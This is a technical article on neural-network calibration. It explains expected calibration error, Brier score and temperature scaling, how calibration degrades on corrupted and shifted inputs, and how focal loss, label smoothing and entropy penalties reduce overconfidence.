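# Focal loss, label smoothing and entropy penalties: does their calibration hold on perturbed inputs?

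## Calibration, and why it can fail on perturbed inputs

A classifier sorts inputs into one of K classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. For each input it outputs K probabilities that add up to one, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. That probability is the classifier's confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated classifier gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty are right.

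Calibration matters wherever somebody acts on a classifier's confidence. A clinic might let software settle the confident cases and pass the doubtful ones to a doctor, which is safe only if predictions made with 95% confidence are wrong about 5% of the time. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, usually because they are too confident. Focal loss, label smoothing and entropy penalties are small changes to the training loss that make a classifier less confident, and they often improve calibration on clean data, meaning test data from the same source as the training data. But a classifier in use also receives blurred photographs, images from unfamiliar hospitals and inputs altered to fool it, and good calibration on clean data does not guarantee good calibration on these.

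### Measuring calibration

A classifier is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident where its confidence is lower. The usual way to show this is a reliability diagram, which groups test answers by confidence and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Overconfident groups fall below the diagonal and underconfident groups fall above it.

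Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, drew such diagrams for an old five-layer network and a 110-layer one, both trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The old network's confidence stayed close to its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Their explanation starts from cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is minus the log of the probability given to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further mainly by pushing those probabilities closer to one. In one training run, the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by cross-entropy on the test data, while its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

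The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses a reliability diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the groups, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n the total. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers, and they fall into three groups.

| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
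|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 20 | 60% | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| Middle confidence | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| High confidence | 50 | 96% | 45 | 90% | 6 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8%. All three groups are overconfident, but the formula ignores the sign of each gap, so an equally underconfident classifier would also score 8%.

One weakness of ECE is that it depends on how predictions are grouped. Suppose two groups of equal size both have 70% accuracy, but one has 60% confidence and the other has 80%. The ECE is 10% if the groups are kept separate, but zero if they are merged, because the merged group has 70% confidence and 70% accuracy. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) add in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that grouping also makes ECE sensitive to small test sets.

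ECE's other weakness is that it ignores ranking, meaning whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a classifier on a two-class problem gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. A second classifier gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 50%, and is right at those rates. It has the same accuracy and ECE as the first, but it is better because its confidence shows which answers are more likely to be wrong.

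The Brier score separates them. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, averaged over inputs:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

where p_ik is the probability given to class k for input i, and y_ik is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 to 2, lower being better, though some papers divide by K. The classifier with uniform 70% confidence scores 0.42 and the more discriminating one 0.34. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Its drawback is that it mixes calibration with accuracy, so a model can improve its Brier score just by making fewer mistakes. Most careful studies therefore report both measures.

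### Temperature scaling

Training is not the only place to fix overconfidence. Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities with held-out data, examples that played no part in training. The simplest version, and the standard point of comparison, is the temperature scaling that Guo and colleagues proposed. A network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit z_k, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T before that step:

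p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 87% at T = 1 and 67% at T = 2. A T above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and a T below 1 concentrates them on the top class. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

To fit T, one runs the trained network on the held-out examples, records the logits and correct labels, and searches for the T that minimizes cross-entropy. The network's weights stay fixed. Searching over a single number takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 5.5% to 1.9%. On a set of newsgroup posts the gain was smaller, from 8.0% to 4.1%. More flexible methods did no better on the image tasks.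 When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each class, the scales came out nearly equal, which suggests that an overconfident network exaggerates all its logits by about the same factor on clean data.

Temperature scaling does little to improve how a classifier ranks its answers by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers on CIFAR-100 that answer only when their confidence is high enough. Temperature scaling consistently improved their calibration but did not close the shortfall in accuracy on the inputs they answered. Averaging several networks reduced that shortfall more, because it improved the ranking.

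A more serious limit is Guo and colleagues' stated assumption that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. Suppose a classifier has 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on clean photographs, so T stays at 1. Blur then lowers its accuracy to 60% but its average confidence only to 80%. The ECE is now at least 20%, and no one could have detected this from the clean held-out data.

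### Four ways an input can differ

Papers use "shift" and "out-of-distribution" loosely to cover different cases, and what we can reasonably expect of a classifier varies between them. A corruption is damage not aimed at any particular model, such as motion blur in a photograph or typing errors in a review. The common benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, apply noise, blur, weather and digital effects to ordinary test images at five levels of severity.

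Domain shift means the same task on data from a different source. For example, a classifier trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals may receive slides from another, where the laboratory stains tissue differently. Roschewitz and colleagues studied natural shifts like this, including new scanners and new geographic locations, because findings on artificial corruptions do not always hold for natural ones.

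An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to change a particular model's answer or confidence. For example, an attacker might make changes too small to notice to the pixels of a road-sign photograph, in the direction that most raises the model's score for the wrong sign.

In all these cases one of the K classes is still correct, so it makes sense to compare confidence with accuracy. This comparison stops making sense for inputs that are out-of-distribution in the strict sense, because they belong to none of the classes. If a classifier for animals and vehicles receives a photograph of a house number, every answer is wrong. The best result is then low confidence, and the practical task is to use the model's uncertainty to detect inputs unlike its training data.

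Researchers usually measure detection of unfamiliar inputs with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well uncertainty scores separate wrong answers from correct ones, and how well a model tells two classes apart.

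Detecting unfamiliar inputs and being calibrated on them are different goals, because AUROC depends only on how confidence scores are ordered, while calibration depends on their values. A model with 99% confidence on every familiar input and 98% on every unfamiliar one has a perfect AUROC, but it is badly overconfident if it misclassifies many of the unfamiliar ones. The goals can also conflict. If a model still classifies lightly blurred photographs correctly, calibration requires its confidence to stay high, but using confidence to flag them as unfamiliar requires it to fall.

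*CRS-Bench* (2026) tested medical image encoders, networks that turn a scan into numerical features, and found that recalibration cut ECE by 54% to 77% while barely changing AUROC, which measures how well a model tells classes apart. On corrupted images, a model could still rank the classes usefully while its probabilities became miscalibrated. On one set of retinal photographs, corruption raised a model's ECE by 12.8 points on average and by 41.8 at worst. Across 43 combinations, the loss of discrimination and the loss of calibration correlated at only 0.63, so a robustness test that reports AUROC alone can miss a loss of calibration.

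### What happens to calibration as inputs get worse

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) established the problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and online advertisements, and compared ordinary training with temperature scaling and five other methods. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 types of corruption at five intensities, making 80 corrupted versions of each test set. For the advertisements, where the classifier predicts whether someone will click, they replaced a growing share of the category labels in the input data with random ones. They always fitted the temperature, T, on clean held-out data.

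Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling gave low ECE on clean and mildly corrupted images, but ECE rose steeply with stronger corruption. The table gives ECE over all the shifted versions of each dataset; a quarter of the versions had a higher ECE than the upper-quartile figure. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

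| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | With temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Advertisements, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Advertisements, upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

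On the corrupted images, recalibration still beat leaving the network alone, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10, but it did not keep the calibration error near its clean level. On the advertisements, it slightly increased the error. Ovadia and colleagues also concluded that better calibration on clean data does not usually translate into better calibration under shift, so picking a method by its clean ECE is risky. Ensembles did best on most measures, but they multiply the compute needed for training and for every prediction.

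Networks have changed a lot since 2019, but the pattern has mostly held. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that calibration error on CIFAR-100-C rises steadily with severity for every method tested, and that ordinary temperature scaling deteriorates badly under severe noise. The size of the effect varies greatly. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), the ECE of a pretrained vision transformer, a now common type of image network, rose from about 4% to 10% on ImageNet-C, which many users could tolerate.

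Calibration held up much worse on satellite and aerial images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, nearly all of them pretrained. On clean images the average ECE was below 4%. Under moderate artificial cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and ECE exceeded 20% for all but one encoder, nearly always because of overconfidence. For the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery, ECE was 40.3% with temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images and 40.0% without it. Clean calibration also didn't help in choosing an encoder, because the ranking by clean ECE had almost no relation to the ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). Declining to answer the least confident tenth of cases helped less as the damage grew, because many of the errors were made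 with high confidence.

Corruption usually worsens calibration, but it can improve it for models that are underconfident on clean images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older ImageNet classifiers with three newer ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt, for instance, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4%. As corruption grew more severe, the older models' ECE rose and the newer models' ECE fell. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so an underconfident model becomes better calibrated at first, then overconfident if the shift is large enough. Recalibrating on clean data removes the initial underconfidence that offsets this effect. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's clean ECE to 1.6%, but for EVA, another of the newer models, ECE at the highest severity was 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling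 than without it.

Hekler and colleagues could not say which part of the newer training recipes lowered the networks' confidence, and the effect was not a fixed property of the networks. After further training on photographs of skin lesions, ConvNeXt's calibration error grew with corruption again. Still, the result suggests that lower confidence from the start might help calibration when inputs are perturbed. Focal loss, label smoothing and entropy penalties can be used to lower confidence deliberately with almost no extra computation, whereas an ensemble needs several networks. Do they give better calibration on perturbed inputs than ordinary training followed by temperature scaling?

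## How the three losses lower confidence

Label smoothing, the entropy penalty and focal loss each modify cross-entropy with a single setting. Label smoothing trains towards a softer target, the entropy penalty rewards spread-out predictions, and focal loss shrinks the loss on examples that the network already classifies well. At common settings, label smoothing caps the probability that minimizes the loss on a clear-cut example well below one. The entropy penalty also sets a cap, but it is often too close to one to matter much. Focal loss sets no cap, but the network learns almost nothing more from an example once it is fairly confident in the correct class.

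### Why cross-entropy has no stopping point

The usual training label is one-hot: a list of K numbers with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. The cross-entropy for an example with correct class y is −log p_y, using natural logarithms here and throughout. Its gradient with respect to a logit, meaning how fast the loss changes as that logit rises, is

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

where y_k is the label's entry for class k. Training moves each logit against its gradient. The correct class's logit therefore rises in proportion to 1 − p_y, and each wrong class's logit falls in proportion to its own probability. These movements stop only when p_y is exactly one. But no finite logits give a probability of one, as Szegedy and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, pointed out. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others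 grows, so training has no natural place to stop.

With two classes, a network's confidence depends only on the gap m between its logits: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). A gap of 4 gives a probability of 98.2%, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can go from the first to the second by doubling the weights of its last layer, which doubles all its logits. This is the same as temperature scaling with T = 0.5. Its answers stay the same, but its training loss falls to about a fiftieth. If the network gets a test example wrong with a gap of 4, the doubling raises its confidence in the wrong answer from 98.2% to 99.97% and doubles the loss on that example.

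Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, observed this while training a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10. After the 150th pass through the data, average test cross-entropy rose, entirely because of examples the network got wrong. Its predictions became more concentrated whether they were right or wrong. By the 300th pass it classified all the training examples correctly, yet further training still moved examples into the highest confidence group.

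### Label smoothing

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing to improve the accuracy of Inception, an image classifier. They worried that a network trained to give full probability to every training label might not generalise. They also thought very large gaps between logits would make the network slow to adapt, because the gradient on each logit never exceeds one in size, so a large gap takes many steps to undo.

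Their remedy replaces the one-hot target with

y'_k = (1 − α) y_k + α/K

With K classes, label smoothing changes the target for the correct class to 1 − α + α/K and the target for each wrong class to α/K. Replacing the label with a random class in a fraction α of cases gives the same targets on average. With α = 0.1 and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001. Szegedy and colleagues used these values and gained about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, but they did not measure calibration.

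The gradient keeps its simple form, p_k − y'_k, but it now reaches zero at finite logits. With two classes and α = 0.1, the best probability for the correct class is 0.95, which corresponds to a gap of log 19, or 2.94. Beyond that point the gradient changes sign and training pulls the logits back together. For K classes, the best gap between the correct logit and every wrong one is

log(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

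which is 4.5 for ten classes and 9.1 for a thousand.

This formula requires the same gap to every wrong class, and *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that trained networks move towards this arrangement. The paper plotted the activations of the last hidden layer in two dimensions. With one-hot labels, images of the same class formed broad clusters, and an image's position showed which other classes it resembled. With label smoothing, the clusters were much tighter and the training images lay about equally far from the other classes, so much of the information about resemblance was lost. Label smoothing therefore changes the network's internal representations as well as lowering its confidence.

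Papers define α differently. Szegedy and colleagues and Müller and colleagues spread it over all K classes, including the correct one. Mukhoti and colleagues spread it over the K − 1 wrong classes, so the correct class keeps exactly 1 − α. Multiplying their α by K/(K − 1) converts it to the first convention. Their setting of 0.05 becomes 0.056 for ten classes and 0.0505 for a hundred, so the difference rarely matters for image classifiers. For two-class problems, such as judging whether a review is favourable, 0.05 becomes 0.1, which is a large change.

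### The entropy penalty

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all classes have equal probability. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, already rewarded high entropy to stop a system from settling on one action too early. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, applied the idea to large classifiers with the loss

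L = −log p_y − β H(p)

The entropy penalty can also be added to losses other than cross-entropy. In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) call it an "entropy regularized loss" and add it to both cross-entropy and the Brier score when training a language model to classify text.

The entropy penalty is closely related to label smoothing. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on which of the two comes first. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives every class 1/K. Szegedy and colleagues showed that smoothed cross-entropy splits into two parts:

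(1 − α) × (ordinary cross-entropy) + α KL(u‖p) + a constant

The entropy penalty has the same structure as label smoothing but with the divergence reversed, because KL(p‖u) = log K − H(p). Pereyra and colleagues pointed out this link. Szegedy and colleagues had already mentioned negative entropy as an alternative, though not equivalent, measure of distance from the uniform distribution, but had not tried it.

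Reversing the divergence changes how strongly the loss penalizes extreme confidence. KL(u‖p) averages −log p_k equally over all classes, so it grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. KL(p‖u) weights each class by its probability, so a class with almost no probability contributes almost nothing, and the total cannot exceed log K. With two classes and β = 0.1, the entropy term can change the loss by at most 0.07, even when the network assigns probability 1 to one class.

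The gradients show the same difference. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing adds a constant downward pull of α(1 − 1/K) on the correct class's logit, which is 0.05 for two classes and α = 0.1. This pull is equally strong at 60% and at 99.99% confidence. The entropy's gradient is

∂H/∂z_k = p_k (−log p_k − H(p))

With two classes, this makes the penalty's downward pull on the correct logit equal to β p (1 − p) m, where p is the probability of the correct class and m is the gap. As p approaches one, the factor 1 − p shrinks faster than m grows, so the pull fades away just when the network becomes most confident. Cross-entropy's upward push, 1 − p, fades at nearly the same rate. The two balance when βpm = 1, or equivalently when

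log(p / (1 − p)) = 1/(βp)

For β = 0.1, the solution is p ≈ 0.99995, a logit gap of about 10. A setting of 0.1 therefore caps confidence at 95% with label smoothing but barely limits it with the entropy penalty, which needs β ≈ 0.36 for the same cap. At β = 1, the optimal probability falls to 0.78.

The cap also depends on the number of classes. For any number of classes, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each wrong one by 1/(βp). At β = 0.1 that gap stays near 10 however many classes there are, but each added class takes some probability from the correct one, so the cap is about 97% for a thousand classes. At β = 1 and ten classes, it is only 48%.

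In Pereyra and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing of 0.1 worked best in nearly every search, but the best weight for the entropy penalty, β, was 0.1 for CIFAR-10, 1 for handwritten digits, 2 for language modelling and 2.5 for translation. They chose these values for task performance, not calibration. A β borrowed from another task may have almost no effect or far too strong a one. They also proposed penalising a prediction only when its entropy falls below a chosen threshold, to let the network learn quickly at first while still limiting its confidence late in training. This version converged faster, but it needs a second setting, so they mostly used the simple form.

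Label smoothing and the entropy penalty also treat the wrong classes differently. Pereyra and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A network that gives "Audi" a probability of one in a thousand and "carrot" one in a billion has learned something useful about cars and vegetables. Suppose "BMW", "Audi" and "carrot" are the only classes. Label smoothing adds the same upward pull to the logits of "Audi" and "carrot", which works against this knowledge. The entropy penalty pulls the logit of "Audi" up about 300,000 times as strongly as that of "carrot". At the optimum for a one-hot label, the entropy penalty would also make the wrong classes equally likely, but its pull on the least likely classes is so weak that training may never reach that optimum.

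### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed focal loss for a problem that had nothing to do with calibration. Their detector finds objects in a photograph by classifying about 100,000 candidate locations, nearly all of which contain only background. The network soon learns to recognise background, and the loss on each such location becomes small. But there are so many of them that their combined loss swamps that of the few locations with objects. Focal loss shrinks the contribution of the easy examples:

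L = −(1 − p)^γ log p

where p is the probability of the correct class. At γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. At γ = 2, the value that worked best for Lin and colleagues, an example with p = 0.9 has a hundredth of its usual loss, while an example with p below 0.5 keeps at least a quarter. Their final detector also multiplies the loss by a class weight that they call α, which is unrelated to the α of label smoothing.

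Mukhoti and colleagues worked out what the change does to training. Differentiating the focal loss gives the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

The factor g is the same for every logit, so focal loss changes the size of the update for an example but not its direction. g is 1 at p = 0, rises slightly above 1 as p increases, and then falls to 0 at p = 1. It drops below 1 at about p = 0.37 for γ = 1 and at about p = 0.25 for γ = 3. Focal loss therefore gives slightly larger updates than cross-entropy while an example is very hard, and much smaller ones once the network has learned it. At γ = 3 and p = 0.9, g is 0.0038, so the gradient is about 0.4% of cross-entropy's.

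The table compares how strongly each loss raises the correct class's logit in a two-class problem. A negative number means training lowers the logit.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0004 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.005 | 0.00000004 |

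Within this range, only label smoothing pushes p back down. On a one-hot label, focal loss always falls as p rises, just as cross-entropy does. The final confidence of a network trained with focal loss therefore depends on how long training lasts and on what else acts on the weights. Most training recipes include weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and even weak decay can outweigh the small gradient from focal loss in this range. In Mukhoti and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, the last layer's weights at first grew larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy, but the order reversed later in training, as one would expect from the shape of g.

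A larger γ makes g fall earlier. Mukhoti and colleagues warned that at γ = 7 or more the gradient almost vanishes by p = 0.5, so training would stall while the network's predictions were still uncertain. That warning seems too strong, since Komisarenko and Kull trained a network on CIFAR-100 at γ = 7 and its accuracy was only 1.3 points lower than with cross-entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues also proposed choosing γ separately for each example, based on the network's current probability p for the correct class. They wanted g to be above 1 for p below about 0.25 and under 1 elsewhere, and they derived a formula for the γ that makes g equal 1 at any given p. Their schedule, FLSD-53 (sample-dependent focal loss), sets γ = 5 when p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise. It differs little from a fixed γ of 3. At p = 0.1 it raises g from 1.29 to 1.35, and for p between about 0.13 and 0.2 it lowers g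 slightly. The two are identical above 0.2, where most examples will soon be if the network fits its training data.

#### Is focal loss an entropy penalty in disguise?

Mukhoti and colleagues gave a second explanation, which later papers often repeat. For γ ≥ 1 they proved that

focal loss ≥ KL(q‖p) + H(q) − γ H(p)

where q is the target distribution. H(q) does not depend on the network, and it is zero for a one-hot label. The right-hand side is then the entropy-penalty loss with β = γ. They concluded that minimising focal loss brings the prediction closer to the target while also raising its entropy.

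The inequality is correct, but it supports this conclusion only weakly. For a one-hot label, focal loss depends only on p, the probability of the correct class. As Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge, only that class's part of the entropy, −p log p, then matters. The bound is also very loose. With two classes and γ = 3, the focal loss at p = 0.9 is 0.0001 and the bound is −0.87. The bound is lowest at p ≈ 0.63, while the focal loss is lowest at p = 1. Focal loss and an entropy penalty both favour less confident networks, but the bound does not make them interchangeable, so results for one are not evidence about the other.

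Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, start from the same bound. They state it for every γ ≥ 0, but the proof uses a form of Bernoulli's inequality that requires γ ≥ 1. They argue that focal loss reduces the curvature of the loss surface (how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from a good solution), and they conjecture that lower curvature improves calibration. In their simplest derivation, the curvature around a solution shrinks by the factor (1 − p)^γ, which is the weight in the definition of focal loss. This part of the argument therefore restates the mechanism in geometric terms and does not identify a separate cause.

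### Why focal loss is not a proper loss

Cross-entropy, like the Brier score, is proper, meaning that predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) illustrates this with 100 training examples, 80 positive and 20 negative, whose features are identical, so the network has to give them all the same probability of being positive. Cross-entropy is lowest when that probability is 0.8, the true share of positives, while focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a little over 0.62.

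When a network outputs 0.8 for a group of 80 positive and 20 negative examples, focal loss gives the positives little weight because they are easy. The negatives are hard and keep most of their weight, so they pull the output below 0.8 until the effects of the two groups balance.

Label smoothing and the entropy penalty are not proper losses either. The table shows how the output that minimises each loss for a group of identical examples depends on how many of them belong to the majority class.

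| Share in the majority class | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | Focal loss, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99995 | 1 |

Focal loss distorts probabilities most when labels are mixed and not at all when they are unanimous. Label smoothing moves every probability a tenth of the way towards 50%.

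The distortion does not change which class comes first. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the prediction that minimises focal loss ranks the classes in the right order, so in principle focal loss costs no accuracy. They also proved that one can recover the true probabilities from that prediction. Komisarenko and Kull call the transformation the focal calibration map. For K classes it amounts to dividing each output q_k by its own gradient factor and rescaling so that the results add up to one:

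true p_k = [q_k / g(q_k, γ)] / Σ_j [q_j / g(q_j, γ)]

With two classes and γ = 3, a model that minimizes focal loss outputs 0.80 for the likelier class when that class's true probability is about 0.99. The factor g is 0.029 for the likelier class and 1.13 for the other, so dividing each output by its g gives 27.2 and 0.18, and 27.2 is about 99% of their sum. An output of 0.90 corresponds to a true probability of 0.9997.

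Focal loss can produce overconfidence as well as underconfidence. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that its ideal prediction is too low whenever the top output lies between 0.5 and 1, and too high when the probabilities are spread very thinly over many classes. Komisarenko and Kull state instead that the map from outputs to true probabilities never lowers the top probability, whatever the number of classes, but their own formula gives a counterexample. If the top class has an output of 0.10 at γ = 3 and 900 other classes have 0.001 each, the map gives the top class a true probability of only 0.08, so the output is overconfident. This overconfidence cannot occur with two classes, and with many classes it affects only low-confidence predictions.

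### Why focal loss resembles temperature scaling

Komisarenko and Kull used the focal calibration map to split focal loss into two steps. The map first raises the confidence of the network's output, and a proper loss then scores the result. The split is exact, so the gradients are identical. Training with focal loss is therefore the same as attaching the map to the network as a fixed layer, training with a proper loss, and removing the layer afterwards. Because the layer raises confidence during training, the network learns to be less confident than it should be.

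That layer behaves much like temperature scaling. For two classes, write the output as log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), which equal the gap between the logits. The map multiplies the gap by γ and then adds a further amount. At γ = 3 and outputs between 0.6 and 0.95, the addition is roughly another 0.6 to 0.7 of the original gap. Temperature scaling multiplies the gap by 1/T. So the map is close to temperature scaling with a T below 1, and removing it leaves a network whose logits are smaller by about the same factor. Komisarenko and Kull found the approximate rule

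1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85

which gives T ≈ 0.27 at γ = 3. Temperature scaling with that value turns an output of 0.80 into 99.4%, the same as the focal map to one decimal place. When they fitted T separately for each γ, the two curves differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The two transformations match less closely when there are more classes. The multiplier of γ in the rule falls from 0.95 to 0.64 for three classes and 0.47 for four, and at large γ the transformations can differ by up to 8 points. A single temperature cannot fully reproduce the effect of focal loss on a problem with many classes, which is why Komisarenko and Kull suggest combining the focal map with temperature scaling when recalibrating a network.

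Label smoothing does not resemble temperature scaling in this way, because it caps confidence. In the two-class example, it maps true probabilities between 0.99 and 1 to outputs between 0.941 and 0.95, whereas temperature scaling, which divides logits by a constant, can still produce outputs arbitrarily close to 1.

The decomposition also explains how an improper loss can improve calibration. A network trained with a proper loss is well calibrated on its training data but overconfident on test data, because it fits the training data too closely. Komisarenko and Kull estimate that a network trained with cross-entropy usually needs a T of 2 to 2.5 to correct this, and they treat the focal map at common settings as similar to a T of 0.4 to 0.5. If focal loss causes the same amount of overfitting, the two adjustments roughly cancel, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, and the network needs little further correction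 on clean test data. Charoenphakdee and colleagues gave the same explanation in outline, that focal loss lowers confidence while overfitting raises it.

The decomposition also applies to image classifiers, although their training data look little like the example of 80 positives and 20 negatives. Two training photographs are almost never identical, each has a single label, and for a single one-hot label the ideal focal output is still 1, as Mukhoti and colleagues note. But the extra layer multiplies the logits for every input, whatever its label. With two classes at γ = 3, a logit gap of only 1.4 is enough for the layer to output 99.4%, where a network trained with cross-entropy would need a gap of 5. The proper loss applied to that output is then already small, so training does little to increase the gap.

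Focal loss does not always produce this cancellation. It depends on how overconfident the network would otherwise have been, which varies with the dataset, the network and the length of training. If γ is too large for the amount of overfitting, the network will be underconfident. Networks are usually more overconfident on images that are blurred or come from a new hospital than on clean data, so a γ that suits clean data will usually correct too little. Ovadia and colleagues' experiments showed that a temperature fitted on clean data has the same weakness. To do better than temperature scaling on perturbed inputs, a training loss has to change more than the scale of the logits. This is possible in principle because the loss shapes the network's internal features throughout training, as the tighter clusters under label smoothing show, while temperature scaling leaves the trained network unchanged.

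## The case for training with less confident losses

Researchers who favour less confident losses argue that overconfidence develops during training and is best prevented then. Temperature scaling corrects a network only after training, by an amount fitted to clean data. They expect a network that never became overconfident to need little correction and to behave better on unfamiliar inputs.

Mukhoti and colleagues made the best-known version of this case, for focal loss. They raised two objections to temperature scaling. First, it divides all logits by the same number, so it lowers confidence in correct answers as well as wrong ones. Their image classifiers needed temperatures between about 2.0 and 2.8 after training with cross-entropy, but mostly between 0.9 and 1.1 after training with FLSD-53, their focal loss schedule. Second, the temperature is chosen using clean data, which Ovadia and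 colleagues had shown to be a poor guide to shifted inputs. Focal loss affects the weights throughout training, so Mukhoti and colleagues hoped it would also produce features that work better on unfamiliar data.

Later papers repeat the position and add practical reasons. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, prefer to calibrate during training because temperature scaling "lacks robustness when facing distribution shifts". Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, note that recalibration needs extra labelled data, which may be scarce. They also argue that a fitted temperature stops being useful once somebody fine-tunes the network for another task, whereas calibration built into the weights might carry over. They acknowledge that nobody has yet explored whether it does.

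### How overconfidence develops

Mukhoti and colleagues' evidence for this account comes mainly from the run described earlier, in which a network learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Wrong answers alone drove up the network's average test cross-entropy. The rise began after the 150th of 350 passes through the data, when they cut the learning rate, the size of each weight update, to a tenth of its previous value. Test ECE rose over the same period. They called the cause "peak at the wrong place", meaning that predictions kept growing more confident even where the favoured class was wrong.

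A few wrong answers can dominate the average cross-entropy. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 95% on 95 test images and 10% on the other five, which it gets wrong. The average cross-entropy is 0.16. If further training moves these probabilities to 99% and 1%, the loss falls on 95 images and rises on only five, but the average increases to 0.24.

Mukhoti and colleagues attributed the sharpening to growing weights in the last layer, and suggested that weight decay helps calibration by limiting this growth. They tested this by comparing cross-entropy with focal loss at γ = 1, 2 and 3. Focal loss left the last layer with smaller weights. The loss on misclassified test images also rose much less than with cross-entropy, and the predictions on those images stayed slightly more spread out. Calibration improved with each step in γ, as one would expect if focal loss helps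 by producing smaller gradients on well-fitted examples.

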